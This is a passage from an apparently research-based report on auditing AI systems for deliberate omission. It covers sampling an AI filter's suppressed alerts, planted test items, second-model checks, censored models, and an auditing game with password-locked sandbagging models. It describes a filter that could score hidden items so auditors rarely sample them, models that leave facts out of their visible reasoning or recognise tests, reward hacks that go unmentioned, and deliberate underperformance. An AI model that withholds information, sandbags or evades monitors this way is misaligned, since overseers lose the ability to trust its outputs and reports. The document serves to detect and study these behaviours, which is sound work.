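The labels have to come from an independent source. Analysts who read the filter's summary of an alert instead of the original will miss whatever the summary omits. Even with the originals, they may not recognise a well-chosen omission. If they recognise only 20% of the withheld attacks, the recall guaranteed by finding none in a sample of 600 falls from 62% to 25%.

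The complete input has to be stored outside the system, because the auditor cannot sample an alert that is missing from the list. The separate intake record described in the previous section provides that list. Each entry has to be linked to a copy of the alert that the filter cannot edit, because otherwise the filter could remove an alert's evidence while its number stayed on the list.

### A few critical items among thousands

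Even an audit that meets all three conditions is unlikely to find a very small number of withheld items. Suppose the filter withholds five critical alerts among the 49,000. The chance that a random sample of 600 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 600/49,000)⁵ ≈ 6%

The other 94% of the time, the auditor finds none of the five. If the sample contains no other real alerts, the auditor correctly concludes that the filter missed at most 244. If those five are its only misses, the filter has surfaced 400 of 405 real alerts, a recall of 98.8%. That would be excellent if all the alerts were equally important, but the five it missed may be the most important.

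A larger sample helps, but slowly:

| Alerts sampled | Chance of including at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 600 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 27% |
| 6,300 | 50% |
| 22,100 | 95% |

The last row follows from a formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for the sample size. To have a chance of at least 1 − δ of finding one of m items in a pool of N₀, it is enough to sample

N₀ × (1 − δ^(1/m))

With m = 5 and δ = 5%, that is 45% of the pool. Labelling 22,100 alerts at five minutes each would take one person about a year.

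The auditor can do better by predicting where the critical items are. Suppose 1,000 of the suppressed alerts involve administrator accounts, and all five critical ones are among them. If the auditor spends 500 of the 600 labels on this group, the chance of finding at least one rises to 97%. But if the five are elsewhere, the auditor has only about a 1% chance of finding one with the remaining 100 labels. The auditor should base the groups on information that the filter did not write, such as the account name. If the groups depended on the filter's scores, a system could score the items it withholds so that they fall in a group the auditor rarely samples.

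### Planting items of known relevance

Instead of searching for rare items, an auditor can create some. A planted item is a test item whose relevance the auditor already knows. To use planted items with an alert filter, the auditor:

1. Chooses a kind of alert whose omission would matter, and prepares realistic examples.
2. Inserts them into the stream before it reaches the filter, in the usual format and at plausible times.
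3. Checks the delivery record to see which ones reached analysts.
4. Has someone who knows the list ready to stop any response to a fake attack.

If the system withholds a share w of such alerts, k planted ones will expose at least one omission with probability

1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

If a system withholds a certain kind of alert one time in five, an auditor who plants 15 such alerts has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of catching it withholding at least one. The auditor only has to prepare the alerts and look up what happened to them.

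The chance of detection depends heavily on how often the system withholds. If it withholds one such alert in a hundred, 15 planted alerts have only a 14% chance of exposing it, and the auditor would need 299 for a 95% chance. If all 15 reach analysts, the auditor can rule out a withholding rate above 18% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates. The calculation covers only one kind of alert, so testing 20 kinds with 15 alerts each takes 300 planted alerts. And if the system withholds only alerts about one customer, planted alerts about other customers won't reveal it.

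A missing planted alert proves that the system omitted it, but not that the omission was intentional. A filter that misses 5% of such alerts through ordinary error has a better than even chance of missing at least one of 15 planted alerts.

The planted alerts also have to look real to the system. Suppose it withholds one alert in five but recognises half the planted ones as tests and surfaces all of those. The chance of exposing it falls from 96% to 79%, or to 26% if it recognises nine in ten. Auditors can improve realism by adapting records of past attacks instead of writing alerts from scratch. They can also check whether a person or a separate model can pick out the planted alerts from a mixed batch.

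### The precedent in airport screening

Airports have long measured missed threats in this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' belongings. The software records whether the security screener notices each one. The share noticed is the hit rate, or recall on planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take further training and pass a test before resuming work.

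At the European airport in the study, the average hit rate was 88%. When 51 screeners rated the realism of 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was badly placed or aligned or because the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was in a bag.

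Unrealistic threats should be easier to notice, so the researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. Their figures put a limit on this effect. Even if screeners had noticed all of the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, they would still have noticed 82% of the rest (54 of every 66). The overstatement could be larger, because screeners rarely see real bombs and may not know which images look wrong. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted threats also tend to do well on a certification test.

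Planting threats also changes how people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Missing rare targets is a problem for any queue of suppressed items, because nearly everything in it is harmless.

Planted items can reduce the problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

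But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that planting drew their attention to shapes like the planted letter, without making them inspect more of the display. Auditors should therefore vary the attacks they plant. If people who review alerts respond the same way as the students, planting only one kind of attack will make them better at finding that kind, and their hit rate will overstate how well they find others.

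The airport evidence comes from people who are trying to find threats. It supports using planted items to measure misses, but it does not show whether planted items would expose a system that recognises a threat and withholds it.

### Bounds from known relevant items

An auditor can set an upper limit on the miss rate by running items known to be relevant through the filter. If the filter suppresses three of 100 known attack alerts, the same calculation used for a sample of the excluded pool gives a miss rate of at most 7.6% with 95% confidence, so recall is at least 92.4%.

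The bound covers the whole stream only if the 100 are a random sample of all the attack alerts that arrive. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against using relevant items that came only from a filter's surfaced set. That set contains none of the attacks the filter suppressed, so a filter that hid a whole class of attacks would still do well on it. If the auditor instead draws the 100 at random from a library of 2,000 attack records, the bound covers only that library.

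A filter may also surface an alert in one form and suppress it in another. To test this, the auditor sets a fixed procedure for producing variants, such as rewording an alert or changing the names in it, and applies it to each alert known to be relevant. The auditor then calculates the share of alerts with at least one suppressed variant and the average share of an alert's variants that the filter suppresses. These figures can differ widely. If each alert had ten variants, each with an independent 1% chance of suppression, the average would be 1%, but nearly 10% of alerts would have at least one suppressed variant.

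To put an upper limit on the average suppression rate, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari draw one variant at random from each item's set. Each draw gives an independent yes-or-no result, so the exact calculation applies. With 300 items, if the filter surfaces every variant drawn, the average suppression rate is at most 1.22% with 97.5% confidence. Using every variant in each set would give a looser limit here, because the standard method for averaging them (Hoeffding's inequality) adds 7.84 percentage points to the observed rate.

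The guarantee covers only the variants that the chosen procedure produces. If withholding might depend on whom an alert concerns, the auditor should include variants that name different people, teams and companies, because changing only the spelling would not detect this.

### Using a second AI system to check the first

A second model could read all 49,000 suppressed alerts and flag any that look important, whereas a sample of 600 would probably include none of the five critical alerts. People can check the alerts it flags. It is harder to know what to conclude if it flags nothing, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

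Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

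More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The researchers estimate that the three provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

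Larger panels have the same weakness. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible answers.

The closest of these tests to an audit, in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude caught 56 of the errors and one by GPT-5.4 caught 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they caught 85 and missed 65. GPT-5.4 caught 63% of the errors that Claude caught, but only 31% of those that Claude missed. The capture-recapture formula would have estimated a total of 102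 errors, leaving about 17 still to find instead of the actual 65.

The second model still helped, since two reviews by Claude caught only 64 errors. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. The reviewers caught only 14–21% of the errors that consisted of missing functionality, which were among the hardest to detect. These figures are approximate, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

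Asking the original model to check its own work is weaker still. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source.

An auditor choosing a second model should therefore measure how many of the first model's misses it catches, since the second model's overall recall can be misleading. The auditor can test this directly with planted items that the first model suppressed. The auditor also needs to know the second model's false-positive rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports an automated auditor with a recall of 30.0% and a false-positive rate of 16.0%. At that rate, a model reading 49,000 mostly harmless alerts would send people about 7,800 false alarms.

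Choosing a less similar model can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to a panel of six leading ones, the independent evidence doubled, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different developers (91.5% against 93.3%). But an audit can instead alert a person when any one model raises a flag. A weaker model can then still catch what the others miss, though this also produces more false alarms.

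None of these studies tested models that withheld information on purpose. Two models from the same developer might withhold the same things because they had similar training, and their error rates on ordinary questions would not reveal this overlap. The auditor should therefore choose a second model from another developer, give it the original alerts without the first model's verdicts, and still sample the alerts that both dismissed.

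## Telling deliberate withholding from ignorance or error

Once an audit finds that a system left something out, the auditor still has to work out why. The system may never have received the fact, may have had no room for it, or may have left it out because of what people would do if they knew. To call the omission deliberate, an auditor has to show at least three things:

- The system had the information when it produced the output.
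- Its silence depends on the topic or on the consequences of disclosure, and it gives the same kind of information in similar cases where less is at stake.
- Simpler causes, such as a length limit, a failed search or an openly stated policy, do not explain the difference.

None of these three is enough alone. Every good summary leaves out facts that the system had, and a model may say little about a topic because its training text said little about it. Even together, they don't meet Shi and colleagues' requirements for calling an output strategic, which include evidence that the system represents misleading people as a way to advance an objective. But an auditor can usually test all three from outside the system.

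### Ruling out simpler causes

An auditor can test for most of the simpler causes by changing one condition at a time. If a length limit caused the omission, the missing fact should appear when a longer answer is allowed. If a search failed, the fact will be absent from the record of what the model received, and should appear in the answer once the source document is added to the prompt. A model that answers from memory may also lack information about events after its training. To check for an open policy, the auditor can read the published rules and see whether the output includes a notice that something is missing.

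An omission can also be due to chance, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model mentions a fact in half of its responses, whether or not the topic is sensitive. If the auditor runs each version of the question once, there is a 25% chance that the model will omit the fact only when the topic is sensitive. The auditor therefore has to repeat each version many times.

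An auditor can test whether a model's silence depends on incentives by changing only what is at stake and keeping the question and facts the same. Diep (2025) notes in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* that a wrong answer alone does not show whether a model lacked the knowledge or contradicted what it knew. The MASK benchmark, which Diep describes, therefore compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers when asked separately. Agreement among peer models can help an auditor find topics on which one model is unusually quiet, but it cannot show why.

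### A case where the system certainly has the information

Inability is easiest to distinguish from disposition when the system clearly has the information. Diep used such a case, testing whether language models acknowledge being AI. Sixteen open-weight models answered four questions about their expertise, including how they acquired their knowledge. With no assigned role, or with the role of an AI assistant, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. When the prompt gave them a human profession, the rate fell to 36.2%. Some models playing a neurosurgeon invented a history of medical school and surgical training.

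Diep then varied the neurosurgeon prompt in a separate run of 12,800 responses:

| Version of the prompt | Responses that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% |
| Labels the role as roleplay | 12.4% |
| Adds "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Adds "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

(An earlier version of the paper gave 23.7% for the original prompt and 65.8% for the last one.)

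Disclosure nearly tripled when the models kept the role but were given explicit permission to disclose, so inability cannot explain most of the original nondisclosure. The third of responses that still lacked disclosure do not show inability either, because the same models nearly always disclosed under neutral prompts. The effect of permission varied by model. Disclosure rose by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, and the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5.

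The simplest explanation for the models' silence is that they followed the prompt, which told them to be a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. The experiment does not show that they were hiding anything for purposes of their own. They were also never asked directly whether they were AIs. The last prompt lifts a restriction and also tells the model how to answer. Its results show that the models could disclose, but not how much of their silence came from the role and how much from the lack of a direct question.

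The most important result for an auditor is the small effect of the general honesty instruction, which raised disclosure by 3.5 points. An auditor who had tried only that instruction might have concluded that the models had little more to disclose.

### Showing that a model has the facts it leaves out

Auditors are rarely as sure of what a model knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines the harder case of open-weight models whose Chinese developers train them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Earlier studies of concealment mostly used models that researchers had trained to conceal something, and that training may not resemble the way ordinary models come to leave things out.

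The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90. To build the answer key, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which answers these questions freely. They had other models extract and check individual facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times. The key has more than 1,500 facts. For a question about when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China, it includes the year (1996) and the country where he settled (the United States).

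Each model then answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash marked each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. The distinction between unmentioned and contradicted facts matters in an omission audit, because a model that leaves out the date and a model that gives a false one would both score zero on a simple measure of recall.

The censored models sometimes answered correctly. If a model gives the right date in one response and omits it from nine others, ignorance doesn't explain the omissions, because the date must be stored somewhere in the model. This inference is weaker for facts that are easy to guess. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a fact has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. Correct names and dates across many questions are therefore better evidence than a single correct "yes". Occasional correct answers also don't show that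 the model withheld the fact deliberately in its other responses, because a model that learned both a true account and an official one might produce either.

Elicitation, which means prompting or training a model so that it shows what it knows, gives stronger evidence. The researchers tested several techniques, including few-shot prompting (adding examples to the prompt), next-token completion (sampling outside the usual chat format) and fine-tuning on general honesty data. None of them used material on the sensitive topics, so any additional facts had to come from the model. The table combines the ten responses to each question and shows one of the most effective techniques for each model:

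| Model and method | Facts mentioned | Contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary questions | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, few-shot prompting | 85.9% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary questions | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty fine-tuning | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, ordinary questions | 26.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, few-shot prompting | 92.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
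| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary questions | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

DeepSeek never mentioned 49.1% of the facts across ten ordinary responses. With few-shot prompting, it gave all but 8.0% of the facts correctly. Even if it had previously omitted every fact in that 8.0%, it could supply at least five-sixths of the facts it had left out.

Some omission is ordinary. A typical single response from GPT-4.1 mini included only 82% of the facts in an answer key drawn from its own answers, but across ten responses it missed almost none. A model may leave a fact out of one response in favor of other material. If it never mentions the fact in ten attempts but gives it readily under elicitation, the omission needs another explanation.

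As in Diep's experiment, asking for honesty had little effect. A system prompt that urged truthful and complete answers raised the share of facts mentioned from 68.8% to 76.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 26.5% to 26.9% for the smaller Qwen model. Few-shot prompting helped even when the examples were random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the best techniques may work more by impairing the model's ability to hide information than by encouraging honesty. So when a model still omits a fact after being asked to be honest, an auditor can't treat the omission as evidence of ignorance.

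No technique removed all the false responses. With next-token completion, the share of DeepSeek's responses that contradicted at least one fact fell from 37.6% to 5.6%, and Qwen3-32B's share fell from 36.6% to 16.9%. Some of the remainder is probably ordinary error or grading mistakes, since GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 3.9%.

### Asking the model to judge its own answers

The researchers also had the two Qwen3 models classify their own responses as truthful or not, and the results depended heavily on how they asked. In one version they presented the response as another model's work, and in the other they asked the model whether its last answer had contained inaccurate or biased statements.

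| Judge and question | Untruthful responses flagged | Truthful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as another model's work | 80.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, as its own | 77.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as another model's work | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as its own | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, on Qwen3-32B's responses | 89.8% | 6.1% |

When Qwen3-32B judged its answers as someone else's, it came fairly close to GPT-4.1 mini. This is further evidence that Qwen3-32B had the information to recognise those answers as false. When it judged them as its own, it did worse than chance, so an auditor who relied on a direct confession from it would have been misled.

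The results are weaker evidence about omissions. The researchers excluded responses on which their measures of honesty disagreed, and both questions were about statements the model had made rather than facts it had omitted. For omissions, it is probably better to ask the model directly about the missing fact and compare its reply with the original answer.

The study has other limits as an omission audit. When the researchers selected the questions, they told the grader to ignore omissions, so the set favours questions that produce falsehoods. The rates also describe the questions on which one model did worst, not typical ones. A fact could enter the key only if GPT-4.1 mini mentioned it repeatedly, so the study cannot detect facts that GPT-4.1 mini also leaves out. These limits don't weaken the main result, that the models had many of the facts they did not give.

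### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the auditor has evidence that the system had the fact when it answered, and doesn't need to elicit it separately.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. For each topic, they counted how many of its keywords appeared in the model's reasoning and how many appeared in its answer.

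The model gave neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 of the 646 topics. For another 72, or 11.1% of all topics, the reasoning contained at least one keyword but the answer contained none. The rate was highest for topics about legal institutions, politics and history. Neither kind of gap occurred among the 20 comparison topics.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Finding no cases among 20 topics is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, which is higher than the rate for the sensitive topics. The comparison prompts also dropped the words "in China", so the wording changed along with the topic. A better comparison is within the sensitive set, where the 37 topics on technology, science, the environment and rural issues had the same wording as the rest and produced no gaps, although these groups were singled out only after the results were known. Qiu and colleagues also found that answers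 on sensitive topics kept a smaller share of the keywords from the reasoning than answers on the comparison topics did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Another problem is that the keywords came from the prompt. Finding them in the reasoning shows that the model was considering the topic, but not that it had a particular fact and withheld it. To show withholding, an auditor would need a list of facts like the one in the study of censored models, and would need to check the reasoning and the answer for each fact.

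Qiu and colleagues partly did this by giving R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treating its output as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. However, so did "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which a model might use if it took the reasoning for a text to review. Part of the difference may therefore come from the method.

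### Why visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

The method also depends on models writing down the information they use. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) questioned this assumption, and recent tests make it harder to defend.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published results from its own testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Two of the results, as described in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, bear directly on omission audits:

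- **Models need to write less.** Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- **Models can leave things out of their reasoning on request.** Recent models do this better than earlier ones, although they still find it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

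The second result comes from tests in which researchers explicitly told the models what to leave out, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Even so, the change was quick. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the limitation as reassuring. By November, OpenAI researchers wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that they expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

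Training can also remove evidence from a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental training run that put pressure on the model's visible thoughts. Reward hacks exploit flaws in how training scores a model's work. The share of them that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

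Even with these results, if a fact left out of the answer appears in the model's reasoning, the auditor can tell that the system had it. If the fact is missing from the reasoning too, the auditor learns little, because the model may have used it without writing it down. Auditors should therefore treat reasoning as a possible source of evidence of withholding, but never as proof that a system had nothing to withhold.

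Testing can also influence what a model writes. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An auditor who compares a sensitive question with a neutral one has to make both look equally like a test. Otherwise the answers could differ because one question looked more like a test, rather than because of the topic.

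### Declared refusals and silent gaps

A reader who sees a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. A silent gap is a more serious finding, even when the missing content is the same, because the reader has no sign that anything was left out. Auditors can check whether someone who saw only the output would know that the system had withheld something and roughly what it concerned.

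By this standard, few of the 84 gaps in the DeepSeek audit were declared. In 72 of them the answer dropped the topic, and in the other 12 there was no answer. Qiu and colleagues class all 12 as hard refusals, but eight were blank and only four came with an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which at least signals a block. The remaining 80 gaps gave the user no explanation.

A declared refusal can still be a poor decision, and a vague one can hide a great deal. But a declared refusal is not evidence of concealment, and an auditor should count it separately. Otherwise a system that openly declines a question will look as bad as one that answers it but leaves out the important part.

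### Who decided to withhold

Even a silent and selective gap may reflect a decision by people. The same gap can appear in the output because the developer trained the model to avoid a topic, because the deploying organisation instructed it to, or because a filter removed text after the model produced it.

An auditor should check a system's instructions early because they can strongly affect what it discloses. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), every text system disclosed that it was an AI in fewer than 1.5% of cases when instructed to hide this. If the auditor can obtain the instructions, asking the same questions with and without them shows how much they contribute to the omissions. Without the instructions, the auditor can't attribute the omissions to the model itself.

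The effects of filters are harder to separate from those of training. The error messages in the DeepSeek audit suggest that something outside the model blocked those four prompts. The cause of the 72 silent gaps is less clear, because Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service and did not know whether it altered answers after the reasoning stage. An auditor could download the model, run it on independent hardware and ask the same questions. Any gaps that remained would come from the model itself, and the rest would point to the service. Casademunt and colleagues chose their two smaller Qwen models partly because researchers could run them on a single graphics card, with direct access to their internals, so a provider's filter is unlikely to explain the censorship there.

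Those models meet the first condition for deliberate withholding very well, and the pattern of topics fits what Chinese regulation restricts. Most likely, people decided what to suppress and training implemented that decision. Neither study shows a model withholding information to pursue a goal nobody gave it. To show that, an auditor would have to rule out instructions, filters and intended training as causes, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. The auditor would then have to show that the withholding depends on the consequences of disclosure and not just on the topic.

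### A worked judgement

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI assistant whether one of the retailer's own-brand heaters is safe. The product file contains a recall notice about overheating, but the assistant praises the heater's automatic shut-off and its reviews without mentioning the recall. An auditor asks the same question 20 times, and 18 answers omit the recall. The table shows further tests, with invented results.

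| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never received the notice | Read the record of what it received | The notice is there in all 20 runs |
| It had no room | Allow answers three times as long | 17 of 20 still omit the recall, but mention the colour |
| It could not interpret the notice | Ask directly whether there is a recall | 20 of 20 correct |
| It often overlooks recalls | Replace the brand name with a rival's and change nothing else | 2 of 20 omit the recall |
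| An open policy excludes safety notices | Read the terms of use and the answers | No such statement |
| The retailer's instructions forbid it | Read the instructions, then remove them | No mention of recalls; 17 of 20 still omit it |
| A filter removes it | Compare the model's raw output with what the customer saw | Identical |
| It is a habit of praising the brand, whatever the consequences | State that the answer is for the retailer's safety staff, not a customer | 17 of 20 still omit the recall |

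The brand test is the most informative. If the brand made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 against 2 would occur less than one time in a million. Together with the tests above it, this result shows that the assistant had the notice, understood it and left it out selectively.

The last test is evidence against the model having omitted the recall deliberately. A system that left out the recall to protect sales would have little reason to hide it from safety staff, yet the assistant still omitted it for them. A fixed habit, perhaps learned from the retailer's marketing text, fits the results better. If the omissions had stopped, the auditor would still have had to consider whether the assistant was merely adapting to readers more interested in recalls.

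The auditor can therefore report a silent, selective omission that originates in the model, and the retailer should correct it before anyone else asks about the heater. The tests do not establish whether the developer or the retailer intended the bias. To determine that, the auditor would need the training data and the instructions given to the people who prepared it.

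## Testing for sandbagging in capability evaluations

A model sandbags when it performs below its true capability on an evaluation. The auditor could read the file containing the recall notice that the retailer's assistant left out, but a sandbagging model never produces the better answers it could have given. The evaluator already has every answer the model did produce, so there is no excluded pool to sample and nothing for a suppression log to record.

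Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help detect sandbagging. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 30% to 50%. If it answers 4,000 of 10,000 correctly, the interval narrows to about 39% to 41%. But if the model could answer 70% of the questions and is holding back, the longer test only gives a more precise estimate of its lowered score.

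To detect sandbagging, an auditor has to elicit the missing performance by changing the prompt or training the model, then testing it again. A large improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability, provided the change could not have taught it the subject. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since another method might have worked. Elicitation therefore sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but developers and governments need an upper limit, because they use tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards a model requires. When a random sample from a pool contains no misses, an auditor can calculate a limit on how many remain in the pool. There is no equivalent calculation for failed elicitation, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the possible ways of eliciting a capability.

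### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published a test of how well auditors can detect sandbagging. The test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), was a game between two teams of three or four people.

The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password did not help with the tasks, so a higher score with it showed that the model already had the ability. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were honest and could score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks.

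The blue team received the models without the passwords and had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, advanced science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. To win, the blue team had to:

- give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging;
- give every honest model a probability of no more than 50%;
- support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

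The main game followed a trial game with easier models and had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its results between the phases. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

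| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small public model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Someone who called every model honest would have been right about three. In the first phase, the team described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team's correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake, since its strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its percentages to meet the rules for winning, so the percentages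 are better read as verdicts than as probabilities.

### Why honest models looked guilty

The blue team began by looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. People and AI tools read the transcripts and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but a good deal in those of the honest models. One AI tool flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on the science test as a possible attempt to score close to 50%. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing. The team had the original Llama model as a trusted reference, but they expected Yew to perform better and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

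Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusually large gains. An eight-point gain on the hacking test correctly pointed to Oak. But Yew and the reference model gained more from prompting than Cedar did. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to a normal gain.

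The best evidence in this phase came from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Their scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the reference model on many tests. However, double negatives also triggered them, and one of the probes for Oak failed the team's own checks. The team did not trust the probes enough to accept their results over its other evidence.

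The auditors had done better in the trial game, when the red team made only a token effort to defeat them. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model. Reading transcripts and varying prompts can therefore catch some sandbagging, but finding none does not rule it out.

### What one correct demonstration did

In the second phase, the blue team had a stronger model, Claude Opus, solve a problem that the model under test had struggled with. The team then trained the model under test repeatedly on that single transcript and kept the version that scored highest on the test. It repeated this with other models and tests as far as time allowed.

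Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. One transcript cannot teach a model a whole field of science, so Cedar must already have had most of the ability, and the demonstration only had to get the model to use it.

The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking or tic-tac-toe tests, or train Yew at all. When the researchers did this training after the game, one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points. The method therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues believe the extra tests would have exposed Oak and probably lowered the team's suspicion of Yew.

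But honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. An honest model can also score below its ability, for instance by misunderstanding what kind of answer the test requires, and a good demonstration can correct that. The gains in tic-tac-toe were often larger but meant little, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

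The scoring method may also have inflated the gains, because keeping the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If a model with a true score of 50% made ten independent attempts at a 100-question test, its best score would be nearly eight points too high on average. Scores from successive rounds of training are related, so the real inflation is probably smaller. As with thresholds, the remedy is to choose the best round on one set of questions and measure its score on another.

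### Why removal is easier than detection

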